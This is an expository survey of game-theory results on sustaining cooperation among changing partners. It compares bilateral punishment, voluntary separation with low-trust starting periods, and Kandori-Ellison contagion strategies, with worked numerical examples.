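# Community Enforcement and Bilateral Reciprocity When Partners Change

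## The problem of cooperating with changing partners

In game theory, community enforcement is any arrangement in which cheating one person leads others to punish the cheater. Under the alternative, bilateral reciprocity (which biologists usually call direct reciprocity), each person treats a partner based only on what that partner did to them. The difference matters wherever people keep changing partners. A buyer on eBay may never deal with the same seller twice, so a buyer who receives shoddy goods may have no later sale in which to retaliate. The prospect of a bad rating, which future buyers will see, keeps the seller honest. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, compares this seller to a villager who fails to repay a loan and loses valuable relationships with people other than the lender.

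People could avoid the difficulty by dealing with the same few partners all their lives, but they would give up much of the benefit of specialisation. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, describe the usual view that trust is easier to sustain in a fixed partnership, while wider dealings are more productive. How much harder trust becomes in the wider community depends on its size, how patient its members are and what they can find out about one another.

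### The game in each meeting

Most of the theory uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Economists scale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. Two numbers, g and ℓ, then describe the game. A player who defects on a cooperator gains an extra g, and the cooperator loses ℓ.

| Your payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
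|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −ℓ |
| You defect | 1 + g | 0 |

Both g and ℓ are positive, so defecting pays more whatever the partner does, by g against a cooperator and by ℓ against a defector. Two selfish players who meet once will both defect. Theorists usually also assume that g < 1 + ℓ, so that a pair in which one player cheats the other earns less in total, 1 + g − ℓ, than the 2 it would earn if both cooperated.

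Any prisoner's dilemma can be written in this form. If T is the payoff to a lone defector, R to mutual cooperation, P to mutual defection and S to a lone cooperator, then g = (T − R)/(R − P) and ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P) (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky 2020, *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*). For example, the payoffs in Axelrod and Hamilton's 1981 article on the evolution of cooperation give g = 1 and ℓ = 1/2.

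Biologists mostly work with a special case, the donation game, in which a player who cooperates gives up c to provide the partner with a larger benefit b. Two cooperators each earn b − c, and dividing every payoff by this amount gives g = ℓ = c/(b − c), which is 0.5 when c = 1 and b = 3. Here g equals ℓ because a donor gives up the same amount whether or not the partner also donates. In other dilemmas the two can differ. Mobbing a predator, for example, is much less risky when others join in, so g is smaller than ℓ. Clark and colleagues call the donation game a knife-edge case that obscures the distinction between g < ℓ (strategic complementarity) and g > ℓ (strategic substitutability). This distinction does not affect whether cooperation can last between two fixed partners, but it becomes important when strangers judge each other by their records.

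### Two partners who stay together

Now suppose the same two players meet in every period. Each multiplies next period's payoff by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, the payoff two periods away by δ², and so on. This factor can represent patience or the chance that the game continues. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, multiplies the two. For example, a player who values next period's payoff at 0.95 of today's and has a 0.9 chance of still being in the game has a discount factor of 0.855. If δ is only the chance of continuing, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

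A strategy is a complete plan, with an action for everything that a player might have seen so far. Grim trigger is the simplest plan that can support cooperation: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. Suppose that your partner follows it. If you defect today, you gain g at once. From tomorrow on you get 0 in every period instead of 1, and that stream of losses is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) today. Cheating therefore does not pay as long as

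g ≤ δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

With g = 0.5 the threshold is δ = 1/3, where the future loss of 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … equals the cheater's gain of 0.5. This requirement is modest. If δ is the chance of another round, a relationship at the threshold lasts one and a half rounds on average. In the donation game the condition simplifies to δ ≥ c/b, so the chance of another round must be at least the ratio of cost to benefit. The loss ℓ does not appear because a player who considers cheating a cooperator compares 1 + g with 1 and does not risk getting −ℓ.

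No other punishment can lower the threshold, because grim trigger already holds a cheater to 0 from the next period on, and any player can guarantee at least 0 in every period by always defecting. The same argument applies to a community of any size. If everyone is to cooperate in every period, a player who cheats gains g today and loses at most 1 in each later period. The benchmark for g = 0.5 is therefore 1/3, the lowest threshold that community enforcement could achieve.

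When both players use grim trigger and δ is above the threshold, neither can gain by switching to another plan while the other's stays fixed, so their plans form a Nash equilibrium. This is a fairly weak test because players never have to carry out their threats if nobody defects. A Nash equilibrium can therefore include threats that no sensible player would carry out.

Sequential equilibrium is the stricter test, requiring each player's plan to be optimal after every possible history, including those that should never occur, given what the player believes at that point. The beliefs must also be ones that could arise if every player made rare, independent mistakes. Without that restriction, almost any punishment could be justified by choosing suitable beliefs. As Wolitzky points out, a player in a large population who meets one defector in the first period might conclude that everybody else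 had defected too, and would then be willing to punish every partner. Independent mistakes rule this out, since one mistake is far more likely than many at once. Grim trigger between two partners easily passes the test because, once both expect defection forever, a player who cooperates loses ℓ and gains nothing.

The third concept is strict equilibrium, in which every player would lose by deviating. A player who is exactly indifferent between punishing and not punishing may punish, but will stop if punishing becomes even slightly less attractive. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, in *Supplementary Information for Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, require strict equilibria because these survive small changes to the model. Grim trigger is a strict equilibrium whenever δ is above the threshold.

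Grim trigger illustrates a more general result, the folk theorem. Sufficiently patient players who see each other's actions can sustain essentially any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. The theorem shows only that these outcomes are possible. Defection by both players in every period is also an equilibrium at any δ, including values above 1/3.

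### When the partners change

Rosenthal (1979), in *Sequences of Games with Varying Opponents*, introduced the model that the field has used versions of since. His players face a series of games in which both the game and the opponent may change. They form hypotheses about how opponents behave and act optimally given those hypotheses. Rosenthal studied conditions under which the hypotheses are correct on average. The standard version is now random matching. In each period, a new draw divides N players into pairs, with every pairing equally likely, and each pair plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Players see what their own partner did but not what happened in other pairs. If they also cannot tell who their partner is, the matching is anonymous.

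If there are 100 players, with g = 0.5 and δ = 1/3, and only the victim punishes, a cheater has one chance in 99 of meeting the victim in any given period. The expected future loss falls from 0.5 to 0.5/99, or about 0.005, while the gain from cheating is still 0.5. The other players don't know about the cheating and keep cooperating, so the cheater can collect 1.5 in match after match where an honest player collects 1. Cooperation therefore cannot last. Greater patience makes the victim's threat more effective, but the patience required grows with the population.

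Memory is another obstacle. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* points out that direct reciprocity requires perfect recall of the previous interaction with each partner, which becomes a problem in even a medium-sized population if it is well connected.

Rematching makes cooperation harder because players no longer know who did what. A large population does no harm by itself. Suppose that all 100 players could see every action in every match, and that each planned to defect forever once anyone cheated. A cheater would gain g and face defection from the next period on, whoever the next partner was. The threshold discount factor would again be 1/3, even with a million players. Wolitzky notes that under perfect observation the required discount factor does not depend on N. He adds that perfect observation, already a strong assumption in a small group, is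 more extreme in a large one.

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, asked how far a community could make up for this loss by having others punish on the victim's behalf. Jindani (2019), in *Community enforcement using modal actions*, illustrates the difficulty with a medium-sized town, where each resident deals regularly with many others but any particular pair may seldom meet. If someone fails to pay a debt, a boycott by the creditor alone would be ineffective, so the rest of the town has to refuse the debtor's business. The next shopkeeper must somehow know about the debt, and if that shopkeeper serves the debtor anyway, others must somehow learn that the shopkeeper now deserves punishment too. The same problem then arises for whoever is supposed to punish the shopkeeper, and so on indefinitely. Knowing that a person defected last week is also not enough, since that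 person may have been cheating an honest partner or punishing a dishonest one. Two fixed partners don't face these problems because both have seen everything that happened between them.

Third parties also need a reason to punish. In the prisoner's dilemma, punishing means defecting, which always gives a higher payoff today but can hurt the punisher later. The punisher may look like a cheat to later partners, or may provoke a partner into defecting on others until defection spreads back to the punisher. In other games, punishing can lower the punisher's payoff immediately. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, considers sellers who choose high or low effort and buyers who choose whether to trust them. A buyer who was let down by one seller but expects high effort from the next does better by trusting the next one, because refusing in order to uphold a norm would deprive her of a good purchase.

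*The Evolution of Norms* uses "social norm" only for rules of behaviour that include sanctions by third parties, not for rules that leave punishment to the injured person. Kandori uses the term in much the same sense in his title, and he sets out to show that self-interested people would follow such a rule.

### What a player might know

How a community can answer these questions depends on what players learn about a new partner before they act. This can range from nothing to a ready-made judgment of the partner.

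| Information | What a player has to go on |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the outcomes of their own past matches, without names |
| Identity | The partner's name, and so their own past dealings with that partner |
| Word of mouth | What earlier partners choose to tell them about others |
| Record | A summary of the partner's past |
| Label | A mark, such as good or bad, that tells others how to treat the partner |

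Complete anonymity is rarer than the other cases, but Pei gives the refereeing of journal articles as an example. Players who know their partners' names can use bilateral reciprocity, but names alone don't show them how a partner treated anyone else. They can learn that by word of mouth if people tell the truth.

Records differ in how much context they keep. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, call a record first-order if it depends only on the player's own past actions, and second-order if it also depends on what past partners did in those matches. They class eBay's records as first-order, since users see nothing about how a partner's earlier partners behaved. Airbnb provides a form of second-order information, since users can look up the feedback that their current partner left about earlier partners. Second-order information can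 help players tell a justified defection from an unjustified one. A label already includes that judgment, provided that somebody keeps it up to date.

Kandori gave an example in which a community sustains cooperation although each member knows only their own experience, and he showed that a folk theorem holds with suitable labels. The example uses a contagion strategy, in which anyone who meets a defection starts to defect against everybody. This strategy works only if the population is small relative to the players' patience. For large communities, which theorists usually model as a continuum of players, Pei cites Takahashi's 2010 result that cooperation requires some information about partners' histories.

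Contagion is also the reason to distinguish community enforcement from indirect reciprocity, although writers often use the terms interchangeably. Indirect reciprocity means treating a partner according to what that partner did to others, usually through a reputation. Under contagion, players punish partners they know nothing about, many of them innocent, so the community enforces cooperation without reputations. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* contrasts direct reciprocity, which rests on individual memories, with indirect reciprocity, which draws on a group's collective memories. Contagion needs only individual memories, which in the anonymous case don't include partners' identities.

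### Equilibrium and evolution

Economists and evolutionary biologists approach these questions somewhat differently. Economists look for equilibria when players may choose any strategy. According to Wolitzky, evolutionary biologists tend to compare a few strategies fixed in advance and track which ones spread. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* uses a typical evolutionary set-up. In an infinite population playing the donation game, an observer watches each donor and assigns a reputation, sometimes in error, and individuals follow one of three strategies: always cooperate, always defect, or discriminate.

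The choice of method affects what we can conclude from a positive result. A strategy that beats two named rivals might lose to a third that nobody considered, and an equilibrium over all strategies excludes that possibility. But an equilibrium can require complicated behaviour that real people would be unlikely to discover, and its existence does not explain how a population would reach it. Clark and colleagues concede this about their own model, in which universal defection is a strict equilibrium and therefore stable against a small number of mutants. A society that starts with universal defection needs some push, such as random mutation, before cooperation can take hold.

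## Punishing only the partner who cheated you

Among 100 players with δ = 1/3, the victim's threat to retaliate was far too weak to prevent cheating. Players who are patient enough need no help from third parties, so community enforcement is useful only where bilateral punishment fails. If players recognise each other, each can run a separate grim trigger with every partner, so that what happens in one relationship does not affect the others. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) treats the whole game under this arrangement as a collection of N(N − 1)/2 two-player games, or 4,950 for 100 players.

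### The patience that bilateral punishment requires

If you cheat a partner today, you gain g and lose only when you meet the same partner again, which happens with probability 1/(N − 1) in each later period. The expected loss is therefore δ/(1 − δ), the loss under grim trigger between two fixed partners, divided by N − 1. Cheating does not pay as long as

g ≤ δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)), or equivalently δ ≥ g(N − 1)/(1 + g(N − 1)).

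A player who plans to cheat everyone faces the same comparison with each partner in turn, so the condition rules out that plan too. With g = 0.5 it gives these thresholds:

| Players (N) | Lowest δ | Average length of the game at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 1.5 periods |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.5 periods |
| 100 | 0.980 | 50.5 periods |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 500.5 periods |

If δ is the chance that play continues, the right-hand side of the first inequality is the number of times you can expect to meet this partner again. With g = 0.5, an average of half a future meeting is enough, but in a large population the game must be very long to reach even that average.

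The quantity (1 − δ)N measures how rarely a pair meets. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) periods on average, and each player is matched once per period with one of N − 1 partners, so any two players meet roughly 1/((1 − δ)N) times. In a large population, bilateral punishment works if (1 − δ)N is below about 1/g, which is 2 in the example. The same measure applies if δ represents impatience. For example, if 1,000 people discount the future at 5% a year and play once a week, (1 − δ)N is about 0.96 and bilateral punishment can keep them honest. If they play once a month, it is about 4.2 and bilateral punishment fails. Even the weekly players would have to remember who cheated them for about 19 years, the average time between a given pair's meetings.

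Population size matters here only because players meet one partner at a time. If each player met all the others in every period, someone who cheated them all would gain g from each and lose the cooperation of each. The gain and the loss would grow together, so the threshold would return to 1/3. Wolitzky traces this argument to Bernheim and Whinston's 1990 work on firms that compete in several markets. With one partner at a time, the cheater still gains only g, but a community that punished immediately could take away N − 1 times as much as the victim alone could. For 100 players, community enforcement could therefore be useful at any δ between 1/3 and 0.98.

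A few players who always defect do little damage to bilateral punishment. An honest player loses ℓ on first meeting one of them and defects against that partner from then on, while the honest player's other relationships carry on as before. Cooperating with an untried partner does become somewhat riskier. Let ε be the chance that a partner always defects, and let K stand for δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)). Cooperating at the first meeting is worth (1 − ε)(1 + K) − εℓ, and defecting is worth (1 − ε)(1 + g), so cooperating is better if

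K ≥ g + ℓε/(1 − ε).

If g = ℓ = 0.5 and one player in twenty always defects, K has to be 0.526 instead of 0.5, which raises the threshold for 100 players from 0.980 to 0.981. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove more generally that the remaining players can cooperate with each other if (1 − δ)N is small enough.

### Leaving a partner and starting afresh

So far, players have been matched at random. But employees, business partners and couples stay together only as long as both sides want to. Wolitzky describes a simple version with an infinite population in which everybody always has a partner. Each player survives to the next period with probability γ, which replaces δ, and partners die together. At the end of a period, either partner can end the match. Both then immediately find new partners, who know nothing about their past.

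When players can choose to stay with a partner, they can be certain of meeting again, but a cheater can also leave before being punished. If everyone cooperated from the first meeting, a player could defect, leave, and do the same to the next partner, earning 1 + g in every period instead of 1. Even a patient player would gain from this, because no punishment would follow. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that there is no equilibrium in which everybody cooperates in the first period of a new match, so a population of grim-trigger or tit-for-tat players cannot be an equilibrium.

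An established partnership therefore has to be worth more than a new one. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's 1984 model of employment, a worker caught shirking loses a well-paid job and needs time to find another. New partners can create a similar penalty themselves by starting with a period of low trust. Suppose both defect for the first T periods and then cooperate, and either leaves if the other departs from this pattern.

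To find how long the low-trust period must be, measure payoffs so that a lifetime of cooperation is worth 1 and a single period has weight 1 − γ. A newcomer gets nothing for T periods, survives them with probability γ^T, and can then expect a lifetime of cooperation. The newcomer's prospects are therefore worth γ^T. (Wolitzky's survey prints γ^(T+1), one power too many, but its equilibrium condition is correct.) Now consider a player whose partnership has already reached the cooperative stage. Staying honest is worth 1. Cheating brings 1 + g today and, if the cheater survives, a newcomer's prospects tomorrow, which together are worth (1 − γ)(1 + g) + γ·γ^T. Honesty is at least as good if this is no more than 1, or

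γ^(T+1) ≤ γ − (1 − γ)g.

With γ = 0.9 and g = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.85. Immediate cooperation (T = 0) fails because the left-hand side is 0.9, which exceeds 0.85. One period of mutual defection (T = 1) is enough because it lowers the left-hand side to 0.81. A newcomer's prospects are then worth 0.9.

Rearranging the condition gives g ≤ γ + γ² + … + γ^T. The gain from cheating must not exceed the value of the cooperation the cheater would miss while earning a new partner's trust. However large T is, the sum stays below γ/(1 − γ), so γ must be above g/(1 + g), the threshold for two fixed partners. When γ is only slightly above that threshold, a newcomer gains little from cooperation. At γ = 0.4, low trust has to last two periods and a newcomer's prospects are worth only 16% of full cooperation, whereas at γ = 0.99 one period is enough and they are worth 99%. When γ is close to 1, the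 number of periods required is roughly g.

Population size does not affect this. Players in an infinite population can cooperate after one period of low trust when γ = 0.5, while 1,000 players who are repeatedly rematched at random need δ = 0.998 to cooperate.

New partners can also make starting over unattractive by exchanging costly gifts instead of both defecting at first. Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, discuss examples such as engagement rings and lavish business dinners. A cheater who survives has to exchange gifts again with a new partner, so the net loss to each partner need only be g/γ, or 0.56 in the example, compared with 1 for a period of mutual defection. The gifts must be worth less to the recipient than they cost the giver, since otherwise exchanging them would involve no net loss.

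All such customs are hard to sustain because two people who have just met would do better to skip the gifts or the waiting and cooperate at once. As long as everyone else observes the custom, anyone who leaves must go through it again with a new partner, so the pair can trust each other. But if every pair does this, nobody observes the custom and cheating becomes worthwhile again. Ghosh and Ray call a norm bilaterally rational if no pair would want to depart from it in this way. Simple waiting periods fail this test when everyone is known to be patient.

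### How habitual defectors can help

*Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (Ghosh and Ray, 1996) adds a group of myopic players, who care only about today's payoff and so always defect. Their presence can make cooperation possible, because anyone who leaves a good partner risks meeting one of them.

Suppose that a share π of the people looking for a partner are willing to cooperate from the first meeting. Partners who both cooperate stay together. A willing player who meets a defector loses ℓ and searches again. Someone who cheats each new partner earns π(1 + g) per period on average, so a willing newcomer must expect to earn at least as much. With g = ℓ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this condition holds when π is between about 0.06 and 0.61. Cheaters find victims too easily when π is higher, and willing newcomers lose too much before they find each other when it is lower.

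Habitual defectors can plausibly make up at least 39% of the people looking for a partner, because they keep coming back to the pool while cooperators leave it once they find each other. If one player in ten always defects and goes back to searching every period, defectors make up about 41% of the pool in the example, and immediate cooperation is an equilibrium. A willing newcomer's prospects are then worth about 0.90, the same as in a population with no defectors and one period of low trust. If the defectors all became patient, immediate cooperation would collapse, so having more patient players can make cooperation harder to sustain, even though more patience in each player makes it easier.

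*Cooperation in Anonymous Dynamic Social Networks* (Lucier, Rogers and Immorlica, 2013) finds the same sorting when players can have several partners at once. Defectors lose their partners every period and have to search for new ones, so a stranger who proposes a partnership is less likely to be a cooperator than a player picked at random from the population. Depending on the payoffs, even extremely patient players may all cooperate, never cooperate, or settle into a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors.

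Habitual defectors also give new pairs a reason not to skip the waiting. When the stakes can vary, two strangers who may be dealing with a defector want to start small to protect themselves. A lender might offer a small "testing loan" before a large one, a practice Aleem described in a 1990 study of rural lending in Pakistan. Ghosh and Ray show that a bilaterally rational norm exists only if the share of patient players in the pool is below a threshold. When one exists, no other sustainable norm would give patient players a higher payoff. Studies from Thailand, Vietnam and Madagascar find that terms improve as business relationships grow older, which fits this account. The pattern does not show how much of the improvement comes from deterring cheats and how much from lenders learning who is reliable.

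### Different degrees of trust

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that a population of identical, patient players can produce a similar effect by itself. Some players cooperate at once with a new partner, while others insist on one period of mutual defection first. Two players of the same sort stay together. In a mixed pair, the player who cooperates at once gets cheated and the match ends. Leaving a partner of your own sort is therefore risky even though nobody is a habitual defector.

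In the main example, the temptation to cheat is small (g is about 0.09) and a partnership survives each period with probability 0.9025. The population can settle at a stable mixture in which nearly nine players in ten are trusting and cooperate immediately, while the rest are cautious. If the share of trusting players rises above this level, cautious players earn more, and if it falls slightly below, trusting players do. Each player's average payoff is about 0.99 of the payoff from full cooperation, compared with 0.90 if all players were cautious. This result requires a small temptation to cheat. With g = ℓ = 0.5 and a survival probability of 0.9, cautious players earn more in any mixture, so the two types cannot coexist.

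Players can also improve on a uniform waiting period by making the wait depend on a partner's appearance. Wolitzky describes a 2006 model by Eeckhout in which skin colour, although irrelevant to payoffs, determines how soon two people begin to cooperate. Average payoffs rise because some pairs no longer have to wait, but segregation could also persist in this way without anyone being prejudiced.

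A population may not settle on the best of these arrangements. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) models a population in which more successful plans spread by imitation. Each plan is a fixed sequence of actions, and a pair starts again from the beginning when their actions differ. Every stable plan that leads to cooperation begins with a "hazing period" of defection. The population reaches plans with longer hazing than necessary from a wider range of starting points, so players often end up waiting too long to cooperate.

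In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, players who have reached the cooperative stage can give each other a letter to show to later partners. Nobody can verify the letter's contents, but its existence alone allows new pairs to start cooperating sooner.

Without such help, players must rely on their own dealings. When they are rematched at random, they must recognise up to N − 1 partners, remember how each one treated them, and meet each one often enough for the memory to matter. Partners who can stay together need to remember only their current relationship, but both must want it to continue. A traveller who rents an apartment for one weekend and does not plan to return has no relationship to lose, so the owner can do nothing about any damage unless other owners will also turn the traveller away.

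## Contagion among anonymous players

The other owners could turn the traveller away if they knew who had caused the damage. Kandori showed that the contagion strategy can deter cheating even without this knowledge. If you cheat, your victim can't identify you later and so defects against every later partner. Those partners start to defect too, and eventually you meet people who defect against you without knowing that you started it.

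### Four players

Suppose that you are one of four players, that everybody has cooperated so far, and that you cheat your partner today. You earn 1 + g. From tomorrow on, you and your victim both defect. Call the two of you infected and the other two players healthy. Tomorrow there are two possibilities:

- With probability 1/3 you meet your victim again. You both get 0, the healthy players cooperate with each other, and there are still two infected players in the next period.
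- With probability 2/3 you meet a healthy player, and your victim meets the other one. You earn 1 + g a second time. From then on all four players defect, and you get 0.

Let V be what you can expect from tomorrow on, valued as of tomorrow. In the first case you face the same prospects again one period later, so

V = (2/3)(1 + g) + (1/3)δV, which gives V = 2(1 + g)/(3 − δ).

Cheating is therefore worth 1 + g + δV, or (1 + g)(3 + δ)/(3 − δ), while cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − δ). Cheating does not pay as long as

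(1 + g)(3 + δ)(1 − δ) ≤ 3 − δ.

With g = 0.5 this requires δ to be at least about 0.535, compared with 0.6 for bilateral punishment among four players. At δ = 0.6 the victim's retaliation alone would leave a cheater exactly as well off as an honest player, whereas under contagion a cheater gets 2.25 and an honest player 2.5. Contagion therefore works with less patient players here. It also requires less information, since bilateral punishment works only if players recognise each other. But if somebody does cheat, contagion ends all six relationships among the four players, in 2.5 periods on average counting the period of the first defection, while bilateral punishment ends only one.

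### How fast a breakdown spreads

The same calculation is harder in a larger group because the number of infected players can grow in many different ways. Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, reduce it to one number, which they call the contact rate. Suppose there are k infected players, including you, and let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be your chances of meeting a healthy player now, next period, the period after, and so on. Your contact rate is

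φ_k = (1 − δ)(s₀ + δs₁ + δ²s₂ + …).

If δ is the chance that play continues, φ_k is the expected number of meetings with healthy players divided by the expected length of the game. A defector gets 1 + g from each healthy partner and 0 from each infected one, so defecting forever is worth φ_k(1 + g)/(1 − δ). Cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), so in a population of any size, a player gains nothing by cheating as long as φ₁ ≤ 1/(1 + g). With g = 0.5, this means that a cheater's partners are healthy at most two-thirds of the time. For four players, φ₁ is (1 − δ)(3 + δ)/(3 − δ), which gives the condition above.

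Camera and Gioffré compute the contact rate in general from a matrix Q and a vector σ. The entries of Q are the probabilities of going from k infected players to k′ in one period. The entries of σ, (N − k)/(N − 1), are the chances that an infected player meets a healthy one. The contact rates are the entries of (1 − δ)(I − δQ)⁻¹σ, where I is the identity matrix.

In a large population, the contact rate depends mainly on how long the breakdown takes to spread. At first, infected players hardly ever meet each other, so each infects someone new and their number doubles every period. Towards the end, few healthy players remain, and each stays healthy only by meeting another healthy player. If a share h of the population is healthy in one period, about h² will be healthy in the next. Among 1,000 players, about 36% are still healthy ten periods after the first defection and about 2% after twelve.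 A breakdown among a million players takes only about ten periods longer.

A cheater in a population of N can therefore expect roughly log₂ N profitable periods before almost everyone defects. A player who could earn 1 + g for T periods and nothing afterwards would do at least as well by staying honest if δ^T ≥ g/(1 + g). With T = 1, this is the condition for two fixed partners. The thresholds below are for g = 0.5, and those for contagion in the larger populations assume that defection spreads at its average speed.

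| Players (N) | Lowest δ, bilateral punishment | Lowest δ, contagion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.535 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999998 | 0.945 |

Wolitzky's general condition for large populations is that contagion deters cheating if (1 − δ)log N is small. Bilateral punishment needs (1 − δ)N to be small, which is much harder to satisfy. For the 1,000 people who play once a month and discount the future at 5% a year, (1 − δ)N is about 4.2, too high for bilateral punishment to work. But (1 − δ)log₂ N is only about 0.04, so the threat of a general breakdown would easily keep them honest. News that passes only through meetings between pairs could not spread much faster than contagion does, because the number of people it has reached can at most double each period.

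Contagion stops working if the population is large enough, however patient the players are. At δ = 0.9 and g = 0.5, it works up to about 2,000 players. This limit is higher if players can observe some matches besides their own, because the breakdown then spreads faster. Camera and Gioffré show that an additional observation never raises the contact rate. If everyone observes every match, a cheater meets a cooperator only once, φ₁ is 1 − δ, and the threshold is again 1/3.

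### Whether the victim passes it on

These thresholds establish only a Nash equilibrium, so a victim might prefer not to carry out the threat. Suppose that someone cheats you in the first period. Because mistakes are independent, you conclude that only the two of you are infected. Defecting tomorrow will probably gain you g, but it will also infect another player and make everyone defect against you sooner. You could instead cooperate for a while to slow the breakdown.

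With four players we can calculate exactly when this is worthwhile. Suppose you cooperate tomorrow and defect from then on. With probability 1/3 you meet the cheater and lose ℓ. With probability 2/3 you meet a healthy player and give up g, but that player stays healthy for one more period. Meanwhile the cheater infects the fourth player. In the following period you have a 1/3 chance of meeting the one remaining healthy player and earning 1 + g, which you could not have done if you had defected. So cooperating costs (2/3)g + (1/3)ℓ and brings an expected benefit of (2/3)δ(1 + g)/3. You will defect as long as

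2g + ℓ ≥ (2/3)δ(1 + g).

When g = ℓ = 0.5, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is δ, so the victim always defects. With lower stakes of g = ℓ = 0.1, four players are patient enough not to cheat if δ is at least 0.21, but a victim defects only if δ is at most 0.41. Between these values, contagion is a sequential equilibrium. At δ = 0.9 it isn't, because a victim values future cooperation too much to help spread defection.

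Kandori proved that, for any g and N, contagion is a sequential equilibrium if δ and ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector, are both high enough. Camera and Gioffré show that ℓ ≥ N − 2 is always enough to make a victim start defecting, whatever the discount factor and however many infected players the victim believes there are. With four players, a much smaller ℓ is often enough, as the examples show. In a large population ℓ may have to be very high, because a victim who goes back to cooperating will rarely meet another defector soon and so seldom loses ℓ. With 100 players and g = 0.5, for instance, Camera and Gioffré's formula implies that a very patient victim would go back to cooperating unless ℓ were at least about 12, meaning that a player cheated once would lose as much as 12 periods of cooperation are worth. Pei calls the losses that Kandori's theorem requires in large populations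 implausible.

A large g also helps, since it gives the victim more to gain from defecting. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, used a game with g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.9, in which contagion is a sequential equilibrium for their groups of 6 and of 14. Fourteen players who recognised each other would need δ of at least 0.929 to rely on bilateral punishment. (In the laboratory, their randomly matched subjects soon stopped cooperating all the same.)

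### Ellison's two repairs

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, removed the restriction on ℓ by making the punishment milder. Fear of a breakdown in cooperation deters players from cheating, but it also makes victims hesitate to punish. Patient players fear a breakdown more than is necessary to keep them honest, so a milder punishment can still deter cheating while making victims more willing to carry it out.

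Ellison's proof depends on how much an additional infection harms the player who causes it. If k other players are already infected and you infect one more, you lose 1 + g in a later period only if you then meet someone whom the breakdown reached through your new victim but would not have reached through the other k. The larger k is, the fewer such people there are, so an extra infection harms you most when nobody else is infected.

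The punishment can be made less severe until a player who has seen only cooperation is indifferent between cheating and cooperating. For that player, the immediate gain g from cheating equals the future payoff lost by starting a breakdown of cooperation. A player who has already met a defection prefers to defect too, whatever the values of g, ℓ and N. If the next partner is still cooperating, defecting gains the same g and sacrifices less future payoff than the first cheater would lose. If the next partner is already defecting, defecting avoids the loss ℓ and has no further consequences.

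A public random draw after each period can make the punishment less severe. Punishment continues with probability q, and with probability 1 − q there is an amnesty, in which everyone forgets past defections and cooperates again. A breakdown then matters only until the first amnesty, so players weight its effects t periods away by (δq)^t instead of δ^t, as if their discount factor were δq. In the example with four players and g = ℓ = 0.1, contagion worked for discount factors between 0.21 and 0.41. If the true δ is 0.9, any q between about 0.24 and 0.45 brings δq into this range; q = 1/3, for instance, gives 0.3. Camera and Gioffré point out that forgiveness also makes cheating more attractive. The minimum discount factor that keeps players honest rises from 0.21 to 0.21/q, or 0.63 when q = 1/3.

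Ellison's other method, which needs no public draw, divides time into n separate threads. The first consists of periods 0, n, 2n and so on, and the second of periods 1, n + 1, 2n + 1 and so on. A defection in one thread affects behaviour only in that thread. Consecutive rounds of a thread are n periods apart, so the discount factor between them is δⁿ. With δ = 0.9 and ten threads, this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which again lies between 0.21 and 0.41. Any number of threads from 9 to 14 would work. For any g, ℓ and N, contagion works for a range of discount factors, and if δ is close enough to 1, δⁿ falls within that range for some n. Sufficiently patient players can therefore always cooperate in a sequential equilibrium, with no information beyond their own experience.

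Wolitzky credits Harrington's 1995 article *Cooperation in a One-Shot Prisoners' Dilemma* as one of the early results on contagion, but calls the realism of these strategies debatable. Threads seem especially artificial. With ten threads and one match a day, someone who suffers a defection would have to carry on as normal for nine days, punish whoever they met on the tenth, and then carry on as normal again. Everyone would also have to agree on the right number of threads, which depends on δ. An amnesty is easier to imagine, but it requires an event that the whole community observes and interprets in the same way.

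### Mistakes

Under permanent contagion, a single accidental defection eventually ends all cooperation. Wolitzky mentions that Fearon and Laitin started from this fragility in 1996 when they asked why some conflicts between ethnic groups spiral, while in other cases each group polices its own members.

Ellison showed that milder contagion is less fragile when every player has a small, independent chance ε of defecting by accident in each period. If the community holds amnesties and ε is small enough, players can still cooperate nearly all the time. In the example with q = 1/3, an accident leads to an average of half a period of punishment (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …). If each of the four players makes a mistake once in 1,000 periods, there is one accident every 250 periods, so punishment is rare. With threads and no amnesty, cooperation in each thread eventually collapses for good, but if mistakes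 are rare enough, this happens so late that it barely reduces the players' discounted payoffs.

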